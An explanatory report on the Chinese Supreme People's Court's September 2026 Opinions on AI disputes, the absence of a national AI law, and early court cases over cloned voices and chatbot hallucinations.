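# Why China's Supreme People's Court issued rules for AI disputes without a national AI law

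## What did China's top court issue in September 2026?

The Supreme People's Court (SPC; 最高人民法院) is China's highest court. Besides deciding cases, it writes general guidance for the thousands of courts below it on how to handle a whole class of disputes. On 7 September 2026 it published such guidance on artificial intelligence, titled Opinions on Lawfully Trying Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence Disputes (the Opinions). Its 24 articles, in five parts, cover what a judge should do when someone sues over a cloned voice, a chatbot's false statement about a real person, an algorithm that charges one customer more than another, or a crash in a car with driver assistance.

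The SPC's "opinions" (意见, *yijian*) are generally a type of policy document, according to Susan Finder, a legal scholar who follows the court, in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026). The term can mislead English readers because an opinion in an American or British court gives a judge's reasons for deciding one case. The SPC's opinions have no parties or facts, and their numbered articles can make them look like a short statute. English sources give the AI opinions different names. *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls them "guidelines", while *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, by the lawyer Sarah Zhao, uses "Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the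 Law".

The Opinions are numbered Fafa [2026] No. 10. The SPC usually uses the prefix Fafa (法发) for guidance of this kind. It reserves Fashi (法释) for judicial interpretations, which have legal force and which judges can cite as the basis for a judgment. The Opinions are thus a "judicial normative document", and Zhao notes that they create no new law. The court system's own newspaper, People's Court Daily (人民法院报), reported in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) that they took effect on the day of publication.

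### A first, but of what?

Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the SPC, presented the Opinions at a press conference in Beijing. The head and a deputy head of the SPC's Research Office joined Tao, as did the head of its Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property. Tao claimed that the Opinions are the first document on how to adjudicate AI disputes from any national top court, and that they contribute "Chinese judicial wisdom" to the world, according to the text of the presentation in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026).

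The scope of that claim depends on how 国家最高审判机构 is translated. Chinese has no articles, so the phrase can mean "a nation's highest adjudicating body" or "the nation's". The report in Legal Daily, 法治日报's *明确案件实体裁判和诉讼程序规则* (2026), uses the narrower wording, "our country's highest adjudicating body". On that reading the claim mostly holds. The SPC had issued opinions on AI before, but 最高人民法院's *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022) concerned the courts' own use of the technology, with targets such as a reasonably complete set of AI tools to assist judges by 2025. In 2021 it had also issued a judicial interpretation on lawsuits over facial recognition, which are AI disputes by most definitions, though a narrow kind. 人民法院报 allows for these earlier documents by calling the Opinions the first "relatively comprehensive" judicial document on the subject. The wider claim, that no top court anywhere had done this,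 may well be true too, but the SPC offered no survey of other countries to support it.

### Eight statutes and no AI law

In the preamble the SPC lists the statutes on which it relies. There are eight:

- the Civil Code, which covers contracts, property, personal rights and compensation for harm;
- the Cybersecurity Law;
- the Data Security Law;
- the Copyright Law;
- the Anti-Unfair Competition Law;
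- the Consumer Protection Law;
- the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's 2021 statute on the handling of personal information;
- the Civil Procedure Law, which governs how a civil lawsuit runs.

None of these is an AI statute. In the SPC's presentation, Tao said that China "has not yet issued a dedicated AI law", so the drafters had worked on the principle of making full use of existing laws. This is an unusually plain admission for an official Chinese text. The lack of an AI law explains much about the form of the Opinions. The court could not write new duties for AI companies as a legislature could, so it had to find existing articles that applied to them.

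The preamble lists eight laws but leaves the list open by ending it with "and other relevant laws". Article 3 also refers to two laws that the preamble does not name, the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law. The articles on inventions depend on the Patent Law, which is also missing from the preamble.

### Who makes rules in China

China's national legislature is the National People's Congress (NPC), whose nearly 3,000 deputies meet in full session once a year. Its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC), meets roughly every two months, passes most statutes and has the power to interpret them. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations to implement those statutes, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules in their own fields. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead agency for internet content, is the most active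 on AI.

When these rules conflict, the lower one gives way. A ministry cannot amend the Civil Code, and neither can the SPC.

| Type of rule | Who makes it | Rank | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | NPC | Highest | Constitution of 1982 |
| Statute | NPC or NPCSC | Below the Constitution | Civil Code; PIPL |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Below statutes | Network data security regulations, in force since 2025 |
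| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies | Below statutes and State Council regulations | Interim measures on generative AI services, 2023 |
| Judicial interpretation (Fashi) | SPC | Outside the ladder; depends on the statute it interprets | Facial recognition provisions, 2021 |
| Judicial normative document (Fafa) | SPC | Outside the ladder; guidance for courts | The Opinions |

The table omits the regulations that provincial and city legislatures pass for their own territory. Its last two rows need explaining, because readers from many other countries will find it strange that a court writes general rules. The SPC can gather questions that many judges have met and answer them in one text, without waiting for a suitable case. Finder explains in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law* that judicial interpretations draw on many earlier cases but are not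 tied to any single one, and that the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission reviews them and may require changes. The Opinions are a less formal product of the same rule-writing practice.

Government agencies have issued most of the Chinese rules that deal with AI by name. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists measures on labelling AI-generated content, effective from 1 September 2025, and interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, effective from 15 July 2026. According to Zhao, rules of this kind require companies to file their algorithms with the authorities, pass security assessments, control content and attach labels. Companies owe these duties to regulators. The Opinions, unlike the agency rules, were written chiefly for people such as a woman who finds her face in a fake video and needs to know whom she can sue,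 what she has to prove and what the court can order.

### The courts that will use the Opinions

China has four levels of courts. Basic people's courts sit in counties and city districts and hear most cases first. Intermediate people's courts cover prefectures and larger cities, a high people's court covers each province or equivalent region, and the SPC is at the top. A party who loses at first instance can normally appeal once, to the next level up. The second judgment is final unless a court agrees to reopen the case, which is rare. Most disputes therefore end at least two levels below the SPC.

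Chinese courts at all levels took on 37.486 million cases in 2025, according to the SPC's March 2026 report to the legislature (最高人民法院, 2026). The SPC itself received 29,154, or about one in every 1,300. If it had to shape the law on AI only through the cases that reach it, it would have very few chances to do so, and they would come late.

Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou each have an internet court that specialises in disputes arising online, and AI cases tend to reach these courts early. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided what Xinhua calls the country's first case on an AI-generated voice, and held that recreating a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights. In September 2025 it released eight "typical cases" on AI, which are judgments that a court presents as good examples. According to National Law Review, typical cases do not bind other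 judges as a precedent would in England or the United States, because codified statutes are the primary source of law in China.

Chinese courts can read the Civil Code differently, and neither of two courts that disagree has to follow the other. According to Zhao, this has happened with AI. 人民法院报 mentions two well-known lawsuits over AI "hallucinations", false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. In one, the first of its kind in China, the court found the company not liable. In the other, where the chatbot had invented a criminal charge, the company lost. Different facts may partly explain the different results, but a basic court judge with a third such case in early 2026 had no national guidance on which result to follow.

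### Torts and the three standards of liability

Most of the Opinions concern torts. A tort is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation or for an order to stop. Zhao describes the three standards that Chinese law uses to decide when a defendant must pay. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells its users that an accountant went to prison for fraud, and she loses clients. Under fault liability, she generally has to show that the company was at fault, for instance because it ignored her complaints. Under presumed-fault liability, the company has to prove that it was not at fault. Under no-fault liability, the company must pay even if it took proper care, and she need only prove the harm and its cause. The second and third standards apply only where a statute says so. For a plaintiff who cannot look inside the model or see the company's records, the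 choice of standard can easily decide the case. In Article 3, the SPC made fault liability the general rule for AI and reserved the other two for cases in which an existing statute requires them.

The defendant is always a person or a company. As Zhao points out, the Opinions do not treat AI as something that can bear responsibility. The usual defendants are the developer, who builds the model; the provider, who offers a service based on it to the public; and the user, who types in the request. One company may be both developer and provider. In the accountant's case, if a rival had deliberately prompted the chatbot to produce the false story, the rival would be a defendant too.

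### The five parts

Part One (Articles 1 and 2) sets out political guidance for judges and three principles: put people first, support innovation, and maintain a minimum level of safety. Much of this is standard language in Chinese official documents. A more practical passage in Article 2 is a request that courts consider the kind of model when dividing responsibility, including whether it is general-purpose or specialised and open-source or closed, because the people behind these models differ in how far they can control what happens later.

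Part Two (Articles 3 to 11), the longest part, covers torts. It begins with the general standard of liability, then addresses cloned faces and voices, invasions of privacy, personal information in training data, the duties of chatbot providers, unfair pricing, defective AI products and car accidents. Several of these articles protect what Chinese law calls personality rights, which are a person's rights in their name, likeness, voice, reputation and privacy. Others protect buyers. *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, gives the example of a carmaker that exaggerates its cars' self-driving abilities, and states that a misled customer can sue under the Civil Code and the consumer statute.

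Part Three (Articles 12 to 16) covers intellectual property, with rules on liability for infringement, open-source software, patents, technology contracts and the use of data. According to a second article in People's Court Daily, 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a programmer who shares a code module free of charge, and has publicly explained its functions and security risks, may escape liability for it. The article also says that a person who uses AI to make an invention counts as its inventor if that person made a creative contribution to its essential features. Li Jian, the head of the Third Civil Division, told the China Youth Daily reporter 刘 (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, that the drafters had disagreed widely on two copyright questions and left both out: whether AI-generated content can have copyright at all, and how the law should classify training on other people's works without permission.

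Part Four (Articles 17 to 20) covers how courts establish the facts in technical cases, what happens to people who submit false evidence made with AI, and when criminal law applies to the misuse of AI. It applies to lawyers as well as their clients. Zhao reports that anyone who uses AI to draft court papers must disclose this and check that the laws and cases in them are real. Article 20, on crime, was added late. 人民法院报 reports that when the SPC's adjudication committee, the court's highest internal decision-making body, reviewed the text, it asked the drafters to take a tougher approach to offenders. The document still deals mainly with civil disputes.

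Part Five (Articles 21 to 24) covers work around the cases, such as mediation before trial, cooperation with government departments and foreign courts, and ways to keep judgments consistent. One way to keep them consistent is for a higher court to take over a case from a lower one when the case involves major interests or could settle a rule for other cases. Another is the People's Court Case Database, a collection of reference judgments that judges can search. The drafters told the adjudication committee that they would also use the database, along with the Court Answers Platform (法答网), an internal question-and-answer service for judges, to give guidance on questions the 24 articles leave open.

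## Why does China have no comprehensive AI law?

The Chinese government has promised laws on artificial intelligence since 2017. It put a draft AI law on its annual list of bills in 2023 and 2024, but no bill reached the legislature, and by 2026 the item was gone from the list. Chinese legislative plans do not explain why bills are added or removed, so the reasons have to be inferred from officials' speeches and the interpretations of Chinese lawyers and scholars.

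### The record since 2017

China first promised AI laws in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a strategy that the State Council issued in July 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, an article for Guangming Daily, recalls that the State Council called for a first version of a system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies by 2025. The phrase "laws and regulations" did not require a single statute, and a collection of agency rules would arguably satisfy it. In *人工智能3.0*, a volume of essays from the large Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, the lawyer Cai Peng describes the 2017 strategy as an effort to mobilise national resources, with no binding legal duties.

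A promise to legislate becomes more serious when the bill enters the annual legislative plan of the State Council or the NPCSC. The State Council, whose ministries draft many of China's bills, lists those it will send to the NPCSC during the year and, separately, those it is only preparing to send. The NPCSC lists the bills it expects to review. The State Council put a draft AI law in its preparatory group in 2023, and Zhong Lun reports that it was there again in 2024. This is a weak commitment, because preparatory bills have no date attached and some stay in the group for a very long time. The telecommunications law, which officials have been working on for decades, is still there in 2026.

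In 2025 the NPCSC used vaguer language, asking "the relevant parties" to press ahead with research and drafting, with a review to follow as circumstances allowed. Cai contrasts this with the State Council's 2024 plan and sees the change as strategic caution rather than a halt. The comparison is a little unfair because the two plans come from different bodies and serve different purposes. Comparing the State Council's 2024 plan with its 2026 plan is safer, and the 2026 plan also no longer names the bill.

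Both 2026 plans came out on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) has an English translation of the State Council's plan. The State Council promised in the preface to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The plan then lists 14 bills for submission to the NPCSC and another 28 in preparation, on subjects from blood donation to aerospace, but none of them is an AI law. The State Council named the ministries responsible for each of the 14 bills but none for an AI law, so the public does not know who is writing it or whether a full draft exists.

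The NPCSC's own 2026 legislative plan (全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划) puts AI lower still. It lists 15 bills for continued review, 19 for a first reading, and a third group of preparatory projects. The third group starts with 22 laws to be made or amended, each listed by title. It then lists four fields without naming specific laws: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, online violence, and the "healthy development" of AI. As in 2025, the instruction for these fields is to research and draft now and review as circumstances allow.

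An AI bill could still be introduced without being listed in either plan. The NPCSC's plan lets it schedule unlisted laws that the Communist Party leadership wants, including laws to develop "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth based on advanced technology. The State Council's plan ends with a similar provision.

China's leaders have called for AI rules in broad terms. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that China should step up work on AI laws, policies, usage norms and ethical guidelines. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, repeats much of this. As quoted in the SPC's presentation of the Opinions, it adds that China should "explore" rules on who owns what AI generates and on how developers, operators and users share rights and responsibilities. An AI statute would have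 to answer these questions, but the quoted passage doesn't require the answers to be in one law, and "explore" is among the least committal verbs in Chinese planning documents.

Officials became more definite about AI legislation as 2026 went on. In March the NPCSC promised only more research on it in its work report, Global Times (2026) reported. A few days later the justice minister, He Rong, spoke of faster research, according to Hunan Provincial Government's *China to Accelerate Legislative Research on AI, Low-altitude Economy* (2026). On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning agency, said it would speed up the legislative process for an "AI law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI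 legislation, together with laws on shared inputs such as data, computing power and algorithms, according to Qin Jianxing's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) in the business magazine Caixin. China still had no national AI law at that point, Qin noted, and had none by early December 2026. None of these officials gave a date for a bill, and the firmest promises came from the NDRC, which does not control the NPCSC's agenda.

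### What the scholars' drafts would have added

While the government held back from passing a comprehensive AI law, academics drafted their own. These drafts are unofficial and don't show what the government intends, but they do show how much difference a statute could make.

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first version of its Model Law in August 2023, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The group proposed a National AI Office to both promote and regulate AI. The office would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services that could seriously harm national security, the public interest, the economy or people's rights if someone attacked or misused them. A company would need a permit to offer anything on the list, or even to begin research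 on it.

To get a permit, the applicant would have to be a company or other legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and have safety staff, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The office would check the papers within 10 working days and decide within 45 days, with a possible extension of 10. If the company later improved the system in a way that changed its risks, it would have to apply again. Companies whose products aren't on the list would only have to file basic information within 10 working days of launch. The draft lets the office decide what goes on the list, so the burden on industry can't be judged from the text. Depending on the list's length, the permit requirement could affect a few laboratories or much of the industry.

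Serious violations could cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. The group also included some relief, such as a "sandbox" where companies could test products under supervision and with reduced liability, and a list of minor violations that would go unpunished.

The important part for lawsuits is Article 66, which would apply presumed-fault liability when AI harmed someone's personal rights and the developer or provider had neglected a duty under the law. The accountant with the false fraud conviction would still have to point to a neglected duty, but the company would then have to prove it was not at fault. The SPC could not have introduced this standard on its own.

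The CASS group published version 2.0 of its draft in April 2024. A month earlier, a group of law professors, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, had published a separate draft. It centered on "critical AI", a category that covered systems used in critical infrastructure, systems with a large effect on people's lives, and the most powerful general-purpose models. The companies behind these systems would have extra duties. The draft would also let developers train models on copyrighted works under certain conditions. Such training is one of the two copyright questions that the SPC left out of the Opinions.

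A newer draft came from Zhejiang University in October 2026. Scholars told Caixin (Yi Tianyi and Shan Yuxiao, 2026, *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*) that the draft protects users and also responds to three complaints from companies: they must prove compliance with overlapping rules, complete too many procedures before launching a product, and bear costs that are heavy for small firms.

### Explanations for the delay

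Officials have come closest to an explanation when praising short laws that each deal with one problem and that ministries can produce quickly. On 27 May 2026 Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, told reporters that the government had made active use of this "small-incision" and "small, fast, agile" legislation (小切口, 小快灵). His examples were food safety, supplies for cruise ships, shipping and foreign-related intellectual property disputes. At the same event he promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, Ji Chenghai (2026) reported for the state broadcaster in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法*. Wu was therefore describing a general preference, and did not give it as the reason China has no AI law.

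Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS law institute, does apply the preference to AI. In an interview with Legal Daily's Chen Lei (*把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, 2026), Zhi said China would first make rules for particular fields, then move to a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. Zhi argued that field-by-field rules fit better because AI is used in such different ways, and that court cases and local legislation meanwhile provide experience for a national law. Cai similarly describes regulators issuing an interim rule, learning from it and later writing the lessons into a statute. The agency rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI fit this pattern well.

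Amending existing statutes is part of the same approach. The NPCSC has already added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and that article took effect in January 2026. Two laws that the SPC relies on in Article 3 of the Opinions are also due for amendment. The Road Traffic Safety Law is scheduled for a first reading at the NPCSC in 2026, and the Product Quality Law is in the preparatory group of the State Council's legislative plan. The plans list only the titles, so it is unclear whether the amendments will cover self-driving cars or defective AI products.

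China did try narrow rules first, but the dates make it doubtful that the government always planned to. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, before the rules on generative AI had taken effect. It seems more likely that the government considered moving sooner and then changed its mind. However, the draft was listed only as a preparatory item, which has low status, so starting with narrow rules may still have been the plan all along.

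The reasons it might have changed its mind can only be inferred. Many Chinese specialists point to the speed of the technology. Several experts interviewed in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Procuratorate Daily, 2026) brought up the Collingridge dilemma, an idea from the philosophy of technology. A new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to control by the time the harm is clear, because it is already everywhere. Zhi likewise says the right time for a unified law depends on how well lawmakers understand AI, its uses in industry, and how existing rules work in practice. Xu Anbiao, an NPCSC member and the closest to an official voice among these sources, told Global Times that AI legislation is a worldwide problem and that lawmakers have to balance regulation and protection. The speed of the technology is probably part of the explanation, but it would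 apply in any year, because as long as AI keeps changing this fast, lawmakers can say they do not yet understand it well enough.

The government may also have wanted to avoid burdening its AI companies while they compete with American ones. None of the officials quoted here gave this as a reason for the delay, but there are hints of it. The planned law has had "healthy development" in its working title since at least 2026, He Rong presented AI legislation first of all as a way to foster innovation, and Zhi wants any law to give prominence to encouraging innovation. A licensing system like the one in the CASS draft would be a large new burden, and the complaints behind the Zhejiang draft suggest that companies already find the existing procedures heavy. That is a good reason to avoid a law of this kind, but concern for industry is also a fairly good reason to want a law that clarifies the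 rules on data. Zhi said that the lack of clear rules on training data, and on who owns data and profits from it, holds the industry back more than any other gap.

Disagreement among agencies is the explanation with the least public evidence. According to Procuratorate Daily, ministries traditionally write laws for their own areas, which leaves gaps because the risks of AI span several of them. A comprehensive law would have to settle who is in charge. The CASS group's National AI Office, for instance, would have taken over work that the CAC and other agencies do now, and they would probably have been reluctant to give it up. But no official has described such a dispute over the AI law. Overlapping responsibilities also do not necessarily stop a bill. Four financial bodies are drafting the new Financial Law together, and it is on the NPCSC's list for a first reading in 2026.

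### Does China need a single AI law?

The Chinese scholars and lawyers in this debate disagree about how soon China should pass an AI law and how much it should contain, but few oppose one permanently. Procuratorate Daily reports an early consensus among academics that China should neither try to pass one comprehensive law in a single step nor leave the technology unregulated.

The main argument against an early comprehensive law is that it might have little substance. Zhi warned that lawmakers who try to cover every use of AI can end up with empty principles. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law shows what such principles could look like. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates its first paragraph, in which the state "supports" basic research, "improves" ethical norms and "strengthens" risk monitoring. Someone whose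 voice had been cloned could not base much of a legal claim on that language. A more detailed law may be out of date within a few years, and a statute is slower to amend than an agency rule.

Supporters of a comprehensive law point first to the low legal rank of the agency rules on AI. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, told Procuratorate Daily that courts can use the 2023 measures on generative AI when reasoning about how much care a company should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or who has infringed it. Zhi, who favors waiting, also wants to move the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal level when the time is right, to give them more authority. Cai goes further and argues that the agile but scattered approach has begun to show its limits, and that only a statute can balance the interests involved and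 create one national system.

Local governments are testing some of the provisions a national law could contain. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, and a second wave came in 2026. *AI立法地方探路* (Zhang Shuning, Zhang Xuan and Li Xiaoling, 2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, describes drafts in Jiangsu, Guangdong, Hangzhou, Nanjing and several other places. All of them have "promotion" in their titles, but they are stricter than the 2022 laws. Under the Jiangsu draft, a person affected by an algorithm's decision in a field such as health care or finance could demand an easily understood explanation. The Hangzhou draft is meant to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. The Hangzhou and Nanjing drafts would also allow limited trials of new technology whose risks are still uncertain.

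The experts and local lawmakers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that these experiments cannot replace national law on liability, citizens' rights and problems that cross regional borders. On liability, they want the national legislature first to state that AI is not a legal person and that humans bear the responsibility, and then to divide that responsibility among AI service providers, the organisations that deploy the services and the users.

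A national law would not automatically do this. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University Law School, told Chen that the law should concentrate on a top-level framework that names the values everyone in the industry must respect and sets out which bodies decide which questions, and by what procedure. Such a law would help regulators and deal with the gaps between ministries, but it would do much less for the accountant in the chatbot case. Unless the legislature added a chapter on liability, as the CASS group did, a judge would still have to decide her case under the Civil Code.

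## Why did the court act before the legislature?

When the SPC issued the Opinions, people in the accountant's position were already suing. The lower courts had to rule on those cases with or without an AI law, and judges were asking the SPC how to decide them. This is the best-supported reason the SPC acted before the legislature. Another likely reason is that guidance for judges needs much less political agreement than a statute, although no official has said so.

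### Three early cases

The Beijing Internet Court's voice case involved a voice actor surnamed Yin, who had made recordings for a media company. The company owned the copyright in the recordings and gave them to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech product that sounded like Yin. Other businesses then sold the product or built it into an app. In April 2024 the court held that copyright in the recordings did not include permission to clone the voice. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan. The other businesses paid no damages because they were not at fault.

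The Hangzhou Internet Court's case was about a much smaller problem. On 29 June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got wrong information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the error and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, the user then pasted in the university's admissions information. This time the chatbot's reply conceded the mistake and recommended suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

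The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court held that the promise did not bind the company because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make commitments on a company's behalf. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, explains that the court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so no-fault liability for defective products did not apply and the user had to show that the company was at fault. The court found it sufficient that the company had used the accuracy measures common in the industry and had warned users about errors, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). CTILS dates the ruling to December 2025, while Liang dates it to January 2026.

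The third case closely resembles the accountant's. Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, regularly searched for his own name on Baidu, China's best-known search engine. In September 2024 he noticed that its suggested searches connected him with crimes and prison. One suggested search was how many years he had been sentenced to. On 30 September, the "AI answer" to that search was that he had received three years for causing an explosion, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes. Red Star News's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that the same feature had correctly answered a similar question a few days earlier, stating that Li was still practising and that nothing suggested he had ever been in prison.

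Li sued Baidu for more than 450,000 yuan and a public apology. Baidu argued that it could not have foreseen the error, that the answer depended on the search wording, and that the law should not punish a company for the limits of a new technology. It also said that its model had matched Li's photograph to search results about someone else with the same name. People's Court Daily, in *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), reports that the AI made up the sentence and that there was no real judgment behind it, although the answer linked to a page titled as a criminal judgment against a Li Xiaoliang.

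The Nanjing Jiangbei New Area People's Court held that Baidu had harmed Li's reputation, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. The exact date of the appeal ruling is unclear, but Chinese media were reporting it by 9 May 2026. The court's main step was to distinguish the AI answer from an ordinary search result. A search engine gathers what others have published, whereas Baidu's feature had combined text and a photograph into something new and shown it to the public. The court held that a company that does this has a greater duty to check the content. The court found Baidu not liable for the suggested searches, which Li also considered defamatory.

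Li won only a written apology. Baidu had already deleted the answer, and Li had not proved any financial loss. Red Star News reports that Baidu missed the ten-day deadline and apologised only after Li asked the court to enforce the judgment. Baidu has also applied for a retrial.

In both chatbot cases, the court asked whether the company was at fault, as the Beijing court had done when it decided who should pay for the cloned voice. One company won and the other lost because the facts were very different. The Hangzhou user could check the answer on the university's website and had no provable loss. Other people could see the false answer about Li, and he couldn't correct it for everyone who saw it. A company can also foresee harm from a false criminal record more easily than harm from an error about a university campus. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, told People's Court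 Daily that companies should expect trouble with subjects such as criminal records and build in filters and fact checks for them.

Chinese courts did disagree on other points. *China GenAI Litigation Update Implications for Service Providers* (2026), by the American law firm Covington, suggests that the rulings on generative AI up to January may reflect two approaches. Some courts held the provider liable whatever the cause of the infringing output, and considered the provider's lack of control only when setting damages. Others held the provider liable only if it was at fault or actively involved. A company could therefore win or lose on the same facts, depending on the court.

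It was also unclear whether an AI company counts as an online platform, which is generally not liable for what its users post until someone complains. In Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), Xu argued that Baidu could not use this protection because its software had produced a new falsehood. The Opinions' drafters started from the opposite view, that AI providers are similar enough to platforms for this notice rule to apply by analogy. A judge in a basic court could not settle the question for the whole country.

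### How many AI cases are there?

The SPC has not published a national count of AI disputes. Commentators on the Opinions sometimes cite the figure 908, but this counts disputes over data ownership and transactions, which need not involve AI. *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) reports that Chinese courts concluded 908 such disputes in 2025, 25.6% more than the year before. The count probably includes disputes between companies over customer databases, and it probably excludes some AI cases, such as Yin's claim over a cloned voice.

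AI cases do not appear to have been overwhelming the courts, though the figure is only a rough guide to scale. The 908 cases were about 185 more than in 2024. Courts nationwide concluded 36.2 million cases in 2025, according to the SPC's work report, so AI cases were about one in 40,000.

Other sources describe growth in AI cases without measuring it. *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (China Daily, 2025) reports that Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, said in September 2025 that the court's AI cases were growing rapidly. The total given with this remark, more than 245,000 since 2018, counts all the cases the court has concluded, not only those about AI. Fang writes of an explosion of AI disputes but gives no number.

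The number of cases is therefore a weak explanation for the Opinions, and the difficulty of the cases is a better one. Zhou Jiahai, the head of the SPC's Research Office, told reporters in March 2026 that in cases involving deepfakes and AI-made falsehoods the facts were hard to establish, the chain of responsibility was long, and the limits of the law were unclear. The best evidence that judges wanted guidance is a People's Court Daily report that the drafters went through frequent questions about AI on the Court Answers Platform. The SPC has not published those questions or said how many there were.

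### How the SPC drafted the Opinions

In March 2025 the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, told the legislature that the courts would do more that year to protect AI and intellectual property (Meredith Chen, *China's supreme court puts AI protections on its 2025 agenda*, 2025). The SPC set up a drafting group for the Opinions that year but has not said in which month. Susan Finder explains in *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2026) that senior staff of the Research Office led the group because the subject was broader than intellectual property. The Third Civil Division also made a major contribution.

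The group first studied China's existing laws and policy documents on AI, the judges' questions, the People's Court Case Database, and foreign legislation and court decisions. It then consulted local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments. Finder notes that the SPC did not consult the general public, which is normal for its policy documents. AI companies therefore had a way to comment on the draft, but people like Li and Yin did not unless someone in the consultation spoke for them.

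The SPC first mentioned the project publicly in the spring of 2026. On 11 March, MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026) quoted Li Jian of the Third Civil Division as saying the drafting was under way. Li described a cautious approach in which the SPC would publish representative cases and draw rules from individual judgments. On 20 April, at a press conference on intellectual property, the SPC's leading intellectual property judges said the court was working quickly to finish the document.

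On 27 May, Liu Guixiang, a senior member of the adjudication committee, promised further rules on data rights, data transactions and AI-generated content between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026). Less than four months later, the SPC left the copyright status of AI-generated content out of the Opinions, so it may intend to address it later.

The State Council's intellectual property plan for 2026 to 2030 also called for better rules on algorithms and AI-generated content. Tao mentioned it in the SPC's presentation as part of the background to the Opinions. However, the plan is unlikely to have prompted the project, because Tao called it recent and the drafting group had been working since the previous year.

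An earlier annual plan may better explain why the court acted. Finder quotes the 2025 plan of a conference of ministries and other bodies on intellectual property, which assigned the SPC and five Party and government bodies to improve the protection rules for AI. Finder describes such targets as commitments the SPC has agreed with the other members. However, this commitment covered only intellectual property, the subject of five of the 24 articles in the SPC's rules.

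Shen Weixing, who heads a law and technology institute at Tsinghua University, told the state broadcaster that the most contentious issue during the drafting was whether rules would hold back the technology and the industry (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, 2026). He thinks the final text balances regulating AI and letting it develop well, citing the general rule of fault liability and the lighter treatment of free open-source software.

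The draft then went to the adjudication committee. People's Court Daily reports that the members approved of it overall but reviewed each article and asked for changes. Besides the article on crime, they wanted protection for the dead, whose faces and voices companies can now imitate with AI. The drafters added this to Article 4. The committee also strengthened Article 17, which now requires judges to use technical experts and to guide the parties on what evidence to produce.

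Most of these changes help victims or punish misuse, and the newspaper mentions none that eased the burden on companies. Some members argued that companies should not profit from AI without taking responsibility for it. The committee may therefore have been somewhat tougher on the industry than the drafters. This is only an inference from a newspaper account that the SPC controls, and the SPC has not published the earlier draft.

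### The reasons the SPC gave

Tao's first reason was that the Party leadership wanted action on AI. The presentation cites Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo and the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan. The outline dates from March 2026, so it cannot be why the SPC set up a drafting group in 2025. Xi's speech could be a reason if he gave it before the group was set up.

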